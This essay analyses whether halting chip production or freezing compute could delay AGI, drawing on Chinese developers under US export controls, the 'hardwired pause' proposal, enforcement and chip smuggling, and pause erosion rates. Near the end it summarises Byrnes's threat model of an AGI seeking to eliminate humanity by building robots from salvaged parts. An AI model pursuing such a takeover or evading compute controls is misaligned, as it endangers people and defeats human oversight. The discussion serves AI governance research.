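If research labour can replace experiments and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, a hardware freeze can delay AGI substantially only if it begins well before AI can do most AI research. Once AI can do that research, software can keep accelerating on existing chips. An earlier freeze would delay the development of AI systems that could sustain this acceleration, but the delay might be very short if developers were only a few months of work from building them when the freeze began.

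That point may be close. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, cited in the iXBT article on Argon, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind forecast in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months. If labour can replace experiments, a freeze that took two years to negotiate would probably come too late.

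A compute cut could still slow progress after that point, because it would reduce both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. An explosion that would have taken a year on all of a developer's chips could take up to ten years on a tenth of them.

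## What has happened to developers who were short of chips?

Nobody has frozen the world's computing power, so the models' predictions can't be checked directly. The closest real test is China, where US export controls have kept the best chips scarce since 2022. Chinese developers have had much less computing power than their American rivals, but their AI models have usually been less than a year behind.

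### What the controls restrict

The United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026), says that since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

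In mid-2025 the White House reversed a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as the more powerful H200 and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie.

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could usually rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this for data centres outside the United States that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Some operators already supplying that much must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

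Chinese developers kept adding chips under the controls, but they had fewer and often worse ones than their rivals. We can therefore learn from their experience what happens to a developer with less computing, but not what happens to one whose computing has stopped growing. The controls did not amount to a design freeze, a production halt or a compute freeze.

### How large is the shortage?

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China's total would then be about two million H100 equivalents, not much more than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using.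 However, the smuggling estimate excludes chips rented abroad, so Chinese developers could use more computing power than these figures suggest.

Chinese factories can't make up the shortfall soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

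Huawei's chips also lag further behind Nvidia's in training than in inference. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of about three of Huawei's newest Ascend chips, but the training work of eight to ten. Training needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips, so slow links and breakdowns waste more of a cluster's time.

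In July 2026, minutes leaked from an investor meeting of DeepSeek, whose cheap models had startled its American rivals the year before. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the minutes put DeepSeek's computing at about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If these are roughly H100s, OpenAI had almost 90 times as much computing half a year earlier. According to the minutes, DeepSeek also matches rivals' results with about a twentieth of their computing. That gap is much smaller than the one with OpenAI, so the claim may count only part of the computing rivals use.

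### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 are similar, but they depend on which tests are used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, it looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure seems more reliable because the agency committed to its tests in advance and included private ones that developers could not have prepared for.

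The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. It beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

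Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that two other Chinese models were four to seven months behind when Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested them earlier on cybersecurity tasks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

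| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Two Chinese models, cybersecurity only | 2026 | 4–7 months |
| DeepSeek minutes, in Zhang | DeepSeek and leading US companies | Mid-2026 | 12–18 months |

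Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead over China at only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% is the difference between scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on one benchmark, LiveBench. Converting it into months would require knowing how quickly scores rise at that level. Even so, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

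### Does a steady lag mean that chips matter little?

If Chinese models stay about seven months behind American ones, they must be improving about as fast. Computing may still be important, because in the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, the rate of progress depends on how fast computing grows, not on how much there is. A developer with a twentieth of its rival's computing would stay a fixed distance behind as long as both developers' computing grew at the same rate.

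We can estimate that distance. On the figures that Alexander used to update Cotra's forecast, effective compute at the frontier grows 10.7-fold a year. A developer that used the same algorithms with a twentieth of the computing would be behind by:

12 × ln 20 ÷ ln 10.7 ≈ 15 months

This is in the middle of DeepSeek's own estimate of 12 to 18 months. CAISI's eight months would correspond to a fivefold shortage of effective compute, so DeepSeek would have to be getting about four times as much out of each operation as its rivals. Better algorithms or training on rivals' outputs could explain that. The calculation relies on DeepSeek's unconfirmed figure of a twentieth, but it shows that a short, steady lag is compatible with progress that depends heavily on compute.

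A freeze would be a different case, because it stops the growth that has let Chinese developers keep pace.

### What the developers say

According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blamed the entire gap with the United States, including differences in talent and models, on computing. He said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, roughly ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even with all the money it had just raised.

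Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a later funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests that he made at least some of them. He was also talking to investors, which gave him a reason to describe DeepSeek's main problem as one that money could help solve.

Moonshot is more exposed to the November rule because it rents the chips it trains on, mostly abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites an unnamed person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The person also said that chips available in China could not make up the difference. If releases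 came every 12 months and each still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed and fall six months further behind every year.

That forecast is about a compute cut at one company, and chips aren't the company's only problem. American companies have become better at stopping others from distilling their models by training on the models' answers. Sources told Reuters that these safeguards had already slowed Moonshot and helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation.

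The shortage has been easiest to see in inference. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions two days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026). Its K2 model had been very slow a year earlier. As Mint points out, releasing a model openly lets companies with more chips run it for customers the developer can't serve.

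### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have put much of their effort into making models cheaper to run. As a model processes a long document, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, which takes up scarce memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, describes a cache about 2% as large as that of a common design for a million-token text. Storing most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 nearly halves the cache, and most of the remaining saving comes from compressing the stored results.

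According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's September model uses far fewer parameters per token than V4 Pro and needs a much smaller cache, yet its base version performs about as well overall. It does worse on one test of long documents, scoring 45.2 against V4 Pro's 51.5.

Moonshot also saved compute in training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it trained K3 on. If it used 35 trillion tokens, the same number as for a similar Chinese model, Cunningham's method gives roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. That is about a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4, a model from a year earlier.

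Grok models make the savings look larger than they are, however. Epoch AI lists three models from early 2025 with similar scores on its index:

| Model | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 142 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 139 |

DeepSeek's R1 matched xAI's Grok 3 using almost 90 times less computing, but Anthropic's Claude also beat Grok 3 using about a tenth of Grok 3's computing. The difference in computing between the two American developers, xAI and Anthropic, was larger than the difference between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

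Did scarcity cause the efficiency? Liang thinks so. In an unconfirmed transcript of the same meeting, which The Low Down (2026) translated, he said that American companies don't develop the ability to cut costs because they don't have to. But they seem able to do it when they try. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores about the same as R1 and took only slightly more computing to train. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That is a useful advantage but a small one beside a twentyfold shortage of computing. (Price is only a rough measure of efficiency.)

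Developers who couldn't get enough of the best chips have also found ways to use worse ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 10^25 FLOP and 33 days. Meituan had to divide the work among the chips in six different ways to get around their small memories, and the model is still well below the frontier.

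### Why a worldwide freeze would be different

Chinese developers have always had someone ahead of them, so they can read published research, see which products work and skip approaches that failed elsewhere. Some have probably also learned directly from American models. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers.

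Developers that copy a rival's answers, a practice called distillation, could avoid a lot of computing. Distillation mainly helps with post-training and may replace part of it, and post-training is now the largest use of computing. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that it will take 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

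The seven-month Chinese lag probably understates how much a worldwide freeze would slow progress. It measures how long it takes to reproduce something that another company has already built, and finding it first could take much longer. In a worldwide freeze, no leader would have more chips and produce results for others to copy. Developers also couldn't get chips from elsewhere, as Chinese developers did. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, before the controls. Others smuggled chips in or rented them abroad.

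Other differences point the opposite way. Chinese companies have less capital, and Qian notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Liang also said that his company's shortage of high-quality labelled data for post-training was a matter of time, not chips. So some of the lag would remain even if China had all the chips it wanted. A global freeze would also give every developer, including the American ones with the most researchers, a reason to work on efficiency.

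The evidence is weakest on how many chips it takes to discover something new. Qian thinks shortages leave Chinese researchers less free to experiment. Liang blamed computing for the overall gap, but said exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. His example was continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. He admitted that nobody has made it work yet, so the example can't show that a developer with few chips could find the method.

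The next year should be a somewhat better test, because Chinese developers are losing access to overseas chips and to the outputs of rivals' models at the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation would affect updates to existing models first, while limits on rented computing would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, the difference in timing may help separate the two effects.

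## How would a halt in chip production work, and how long would it hold?

In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that global regulation of chip factories, or fabs, could delay one kind of AI, the emulation of a human brain on a computer. According to the essay, emulation takes enormous computing power, and getting that much requires Moore's law to continue. Moore's law in turn depends on mass production in ever more advanced fabs, which are so few and so expensive that states could control them.

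Branwen cites estimates that emulating a brain would take between 10^18 and 10^43 FLOP/s. About 200 GB300s reach the lower figure at peak speed, while the upper figure is about 10^20 times the capacity of all the world's chips. The alternative to emulation was AGI built from new algorithms, which might need far less hardware. In that case, a chip halt would mostly change which kind of AI came first. Developers have since taken a third route, training networks that don't copy a brain but still need vast computing power. So the case for regulating fabs no longer depends on brain emulation, only on the claim that progress in AI requires more chips.

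Branwen thinks chip factories cost too much for regulation to scatter chipmaking among many small ones. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. Twenty companies could make chips with features of 130 nanometres, but only five could make them at about 20. Small factories would make chips so expensive that progress would slow anyway. Moore's law has held for 60 years, but in that time nobody seriously tried to stop it, and governments subsidised it.

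### Who could stop production?

Chipmaking is now even more concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, and *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describe a supply chain in which several steps depend on a single company.

| What advanced AI chips need | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
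| Optics for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Advanced logic, the part that does the arithmetic | Almost all from TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic to memory | Mostly TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

ASML makes only about 60 EUV machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, so a country could hardly import one unnoticed. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could halt production of new AI chips, and that nobody could build a secret fab for them today.

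TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* notes that ASML has competitors who might one day surpass it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a new way of making chips without huge fabs would remove that barrier. It also finds that new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold.

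Regulators could halt AI chip production by restricting advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, without stopping production of most other chips, including those for phones and laptops. The four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). These restrictions would miss gaming cards, which use ordinary graphics memory. An RTX 5090 has about 40% of an H100's peak speed, so a halt would have to cover these cards too, or limit how many anyone could buy.

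### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations that training needs. The chips could also block any model that hadn't passed a safety review. The pause would last about ten years.

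As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones. The plan would therefore halt production of training-capable chips and eventually cut training compute by much more than the factor of ten in the earlier models. Inference compute could keep growing. Some training-capable chips might remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare what they were doing.

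The Toronto startup Taalas already makes an inference-only chip, the HC1, with the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built permanently into its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so it could still be made under a halt that restricted those two steps.

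Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, however, and at the same density Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 350 HC1s. Chips like this also become obsolete when the model they contain does, which limits demand while new models appear every few months. The pause would remove that problem, as its proposers point out in Mint.

### What happens to the old chips?

The world would still have about 31 million H100-equivalents that can train models, and inference-only chips would take time to produce. In the meantime, governments would have to find the existing chips and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian thinks finding them is feasible because the chips leave long paper trails. A business that spends $10 million on computers will normally report it to the tax authorities, since it would otherwise lose a large deduction.

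Checking how people use the chips is harder. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that inspectors could slow the connections between server racks from about 400 gigabytes a second to 100 kilobytes a second. Racks must constantly exchange updates to the model during training. Sending a trillion one-byte parameters takes 2.5 seconds at the normal speed and would take almost four months at the restricted one.

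Inference could continue under the bandwidth limit because it mostly sends text. In late 2025, Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month with roughly three million H100-equivalents. If a rack holds 100 of these, that is about 6,000 tokens a second per rack, or 25 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token. But the limit might be too tight for a model that has to run across several racks, and it would not stop training inside a single rack.

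The proposers assume that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. This doesn't require trust, but it does require verification tools that engineers haven't finished. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into checks that chips run only inference. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder but would let some training continue. Lui is discussing verification in general, not the working paper, and inference-only chips would reduce the need for such checks once they had replaced the old stock.

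### Plans that restrict something else

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes further, proposing to stop all production of AI chips, put existing ones under inspection, and restrict research on algorithms. Governments could make it illegal to publish certain research or run certain experiments, or require an export licence to share results. The supplement estimates that, by a narrow count, hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills. It suggests paying some of them to work on other things, as the US government did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. It says a ban wouldn't stop everyone, but would slow those who continued because they would have less money and fewer colleagues.

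By contrast, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* leaves chip production alone and limits what companies do with their chips. It offers four options:

1. a temporary pause, with all computing going to customers;
2. a fixed split, for example at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish;
3. a rule that only AI models at least nine months old may help with AI research;
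4. a limit on the risk each company may create, as judged by independent assessors.

The second option would leave 5% of computing for making models more capable, and the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5%. A company that had used half its computing for research and development would then have the equivalent of 10%, a fivefold cut. By the earlier formula, this would make progress about 3.5 times slower.

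The US government could impose these rules with little preparation, but they would last only as long as American companies could slow down without losing their lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is somewhat more optimistic. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work so closely. Limits on American companies would therefore slow Chinese companies too, and the United States would probably lose only part of its lead.

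Voters have mostly supported a different measure, a moratorium on new data centres. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in the November 2026 midterms. Texans also elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium.

A local moratorium on building data centres mostly moves construction elsewhere. A national one in the United States would matter more, since most AI computing power is there, but chipmakers could still sell abroad and operators could put better chips into existing buildings. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, supports stopping AI development but says that blocking data centres isn't enough. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call broad bans on data centres poorly reasoned.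 If automated AI research became dangerous, they would rather give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making AI safer or spreading the benefits of existing models.

| Plan | New chips | Existing chips | Research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause | Inference-only | No frontier training, then phased out | Limited by the lack of training-capable chips |
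| Book supplement | No AI chips | Inspected, run only less capable AI | Restricted by law |
| AI Futures Project | Still made | Limits on how companies use them | Limits on computing, or on AI assistance |
| Data-centre moratorium | Still made | No limits | No limits |

Any federal law also has to get past the president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he expects to be much harder at current levels of concern.

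### How fast would a halt wear away?

Better algorithms would gradually undo the effect of any limit on chips. If training efficiency triples every year, a fixed stock of chips gains about 59,000-fold in effective compute over ten years. If efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year, the gain is about 14-fold. The correct rate depends on how much of this progress requires growing hardware. If about half of the yearly tripling survives on a logarithmic scale, as the scaling experiments suggest, efficiency grows about 1.73-fold a year and the ten-year gain is 243-fold.

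Chips also wear out, and nobody could replace them under a production halt. If a share w of the remaining chips fails or leaves service each year, and efficiency is multiplied by g, effective compute after ten years is:

starting level × [g × (1 − w)]^10

| Yearly gain in efficiency | No losses | 10% of chips lost a year | 25% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 14 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.73× | 243 | 85 | 14 |
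| 3× | 59,000 | 21,000 | 3,300 |

If 10% of chips were lost each year, about a third would remain after a decade. The faster loss rate might describe a deliberate phase-out, but even that would outweigh only the slowest efficiency gains. Effective compute falls only if w, the share of chips lost each year, is above 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. That threshold is 23% for the slow rate of efficiency growth (g = 1.3) and 67% for the fast rate (g = 3).

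If inspectors control nearly all the chips, the number that someone could hide matters more than the total. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which summarises *How to Catch a GPU*, concludes that a pause seems enforceable while a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or somewhat more if the cheater takes care to conceal them. If such a run needs R chips today and a cheater can hide H, the pause holds for:

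ln(R ÷ H) ÷ ln g years

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If we treat these as 100,000 H100s, the run needed ten times as many chips as someone could hide. A hidden group could repeat it after 2.1 years at the fast rate, or 8.8 years at the slow rate. If 10% of the hidden chips also wore out each year, the wait would rise to 2.3 years at the fast rate and almost 15 years at the slow rate.

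For a pause to hold for ten years, the computing a dangerous training run would need today (R) must be at least g^10 times the hidden computing (H), where g is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. With 10,000 hidden chips, R would have to be about 140,000 H100-equivalents at the slow rate and 590 million at the fast one, which is 19 times all the AI chips that exist. The proposers acknowledge in Mint that whether the pause lasts ten years or longer depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient, but they don't give a rate there. Ten years looks plausible if progress is near the slow rate, or if AGI needs far more computing than Astra did. At the fast rate, the pause would last ten years only if all existing hardware together couldn't train AGI with today's methods.

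The fast rate is probably too high for a hardwired pause, because researchers would lose most of the chips they use for experiments. A production halt that left existing chips available for research would hold for less time. Restricting research on algorithms, as the supplement proposes, would lower g further. Even a partial restriction would help, since reducing g from 3 to 1.73 doubles the time the pause holds.

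Better algorithms also weaken the limit on connections between racks. One rack of 100 H100s running at a third of its peak speed performs about 2 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is about 1/240 of the computing used to train Grok 4, so a single rack could match Grok 4's training in a year once algorithms were 240 times as efficient. Algorithms would take five years to improve that much at the fast rate and 21 years at the slow one.

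### Could someone cheat?

Experience with export controls shows how easily chips can go missing. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. Prosecutors accuse him or her of sending over $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. That sum would buy 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the number at which enforcement may start to fail, though these servers also contained less powerful chips. *5G CATS* (2026) explains that the controls govern sales but don't verify where chips end up, so investigators in such cases have had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

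A production halt would cut off smugglers' supply of new chips, but it wouldn't recover the chips they had already moved. According to Krueger, the working paper's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That would still leave up to 31,000 H100-equivalents outside their control. Someone who gathered them all in one place and ran them at a third of their peak speed could repeat Grok 4's training in about nine months. Smugglers had probably taken about 3% of the world's stock into China by the end of 2025, so governments would almost certainly need China's help to reach 99.9%.

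Large hidden clusters would also be hard to power. According to the supplement, running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators would take about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take 20. Transmission lines could supply the power more easily, but they are easier to see. Fuel deliveries and transmission lines become less useful as signs of a hidden cluster as fewer chips are needed for a dangerous run.

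Some critics of AI 2040: Plan A fear that tracking chips would require a surveillance state. Semafor describes the plan as a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to temporarily pause frontier AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the plan's chip rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. It includes a guess that the rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. The comparison works well for factories and large data centres, but would work less well if efficient algorithms made a single rack dangerous, since governments would then have to inspect many more owners.

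### What would it cost?

Branwen recognised that limiting chips could do great harm. It would keep computing expensive, including for poor countries, and "any delay in economic growth also kills". The essay doesn't try to show that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

The hardwired pause is partly meant to reduce this cost. Companies could keep selling existing AI, and inference-only chips might make it cheaper. But if factories stopped making the old chips before they could produce the new ones, AI services would run short of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a factory takes about two years, so the shortage could be long unless preparations began well before the halt. Existing developers might also become monopolists, since nobody could train a rival model, and the proposers say regulators would have to stop these developers from exploiting their position. The supplement's plan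 would cost more because it allows no new AI chips, even for inference.

### Can inference chips advance AI?

A ban on training doesn't stop all progress. Models often do better when they reason for longer, which takes only inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* discusses how laboratories can also use inference as part of training, for example by having one model produce training data for the next. The AI Futures Project sees a similar weakness in its own temporary pause, during which companies might stockpile training data and engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

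If new chips could only run inference, nobody could train on that data without old chips. But the approved models could still do AI research, and the hardwired pause would let the number of chips running them grow for ten years. If AI labour can partly replace experiments, these models might find more efficient training methods, which anyone with hidden chips could then use. The nine-month rule proposed by the AI Futures Project wouldn't help for long, because every existing model would be old enough within nine months. Preventing this would take a lasting ban on using AI for AI research, or limits on the research itself.

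## What follows for safety if existing hardware is already enough?

If existing chips can train and run an AGI, halting chip production won't remove that ability. The number of chips needed still matters because it affects who could have an AGI. If it needs a whole data centre, some large companies and governments could have one. If it can run on a gaming computer, anyone with a copy of the program could have one, and if a gaming computer can train it, anyone who knows the method could make one.

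### An AGI that needs a data centre

Chip controls are most useful if each copy of an AGI needs many chips. Suppose a copy takes 1,000 H100-equivalents to run at human speed. The world's stock of 31 million could run at most 31,000 copies, about the staff of one large company. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it could run about 540,000 copies three years later. A production halt would prevent that growth, though better software could still increase the number of copies. It would also force chip owners to choose between running more copies, running them faster and experimenting on the next system. A thief would need 1,000 chips to run one stolen copy at human speed, and governments that tracked large clusters might notice them being used.

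According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model today may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The parameters of each of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Four GB300s or 32 RTX 5090 gaming cards have enough memory to hold them.

If AGI resembles these models, governments can control it much more easily before training than afterwards. Training leaves copies of the parameters on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every cluster that could run it, including small ones.

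### An AGI that runs on a gaming computer

Byrnes thinks one RTX 4090 could probably run a human-level AGI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he writes that AGI would then be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments took extraordinary measures, such as totalitarian surveillance. Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 of these cards by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs, and the owners would still have them if production stopped.

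If training still needed a data centre, limits on training could delay the first AGI. Byrnes doubts that these limits could contain AGI afterwards, because he expects the parameters of any trained AGI to reach the dark web eventually. People could then change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is brief further training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for pretraining.

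How much hardware an AGI needs also affects whether it would depend on people. An AI that wanted to get rid of humanity would still need electricity and replacement chips. Byrnes imagines an AGI that controls a single robot, which builds more robots from salvaged car parts. He says this plan would fail if each robot took 10,000 GPUs to control, but he finds it plausible if each took one gaming card.

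He considers the objection that larger AGIs will always be more capable than smaller ones, so responsible organisations with data centres could protect everyone from careless people with gaming PCs. He replies that a small AGI may still be able to cause a pandemic. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs*, adds that attack may be easier than defence, and that people may not trust a powerful AGI enough to let it defend them. He also points out that powerful institutions full of clever people have failed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. This is a fair warning that capable organisations don't always act, though none has yet had an AGI's help.

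Another objection is that the first AGIs will be so inefficient that they can barely run on the largest clusters, and that by the time AGI fits on a gaming PC, people will have AGI advisers to help them deal with it. Byrnes replies that a small group might build the first AGI on ordinary hardware, and that expecting good advice later is no reason to put off planning.

How long the first AGI would stay in data centres depends partly on hardware. Suppose it needs as much computing as 1,000 gaming cards provide. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. If the cost of running the AGI fell at that rate, it would match today's cost of running one card after about three to four years. But part of that fall in price comes from cheaper chips. If only software improved, the same thousandfold fall would take over six years at threefold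 yearly gains and almost 13 years at 1.73-fold gains. So even if existing hardware is enough for the first AGI, a halt in hardware progress could lengthen the period in which only data centres can run one.

### An AGI that a gaming computer can train

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one gaming card might be enough to train an AGI from scratch. He expects that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could use it. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where every large data centre was and what it was running.

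The number of developers matters even if nearly all of them are careful. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With ten developers, the total chance is 0.1%. With 10,000, it is:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Restrictions on research might stop the method from spreading, or stop anyone from finding it. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement proposes such restrictions. Byrnes thinks the idea isn't worth discussing, because governments are so unlikely to regulate people who test toy models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against large language models (LLMs) will help the researchers he fears most. Those researchers are trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful, and can truthfully tell campaigners that they don't like LLMs either.

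However, nobody has found a way to build AGI with so little compute, and Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably five to 25 years away. Until someone finds one, controls on large data centres cover the only methods that have produced anything close to AGI.

### Late and sudden, or early and gradual?

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that human-level AI would be more dangerous if progress toward it were limited by a shortage of ideas rather than a shortage of chips. They began with a common forecast that computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap within a few decades, that the software would follow within two more decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually attacked the second step, since people can have good hardware without knowing how to write the software.

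Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), relies on three premises:

1. Progress in software depends on rare insights and on experiments that people must do one after another, so more researchers and faster computers help only a little.
2. Hardware keeps improving while researchers look for those insights.
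3. An AI can do more with more hardware, by running faster, thinking better or working as many copies.

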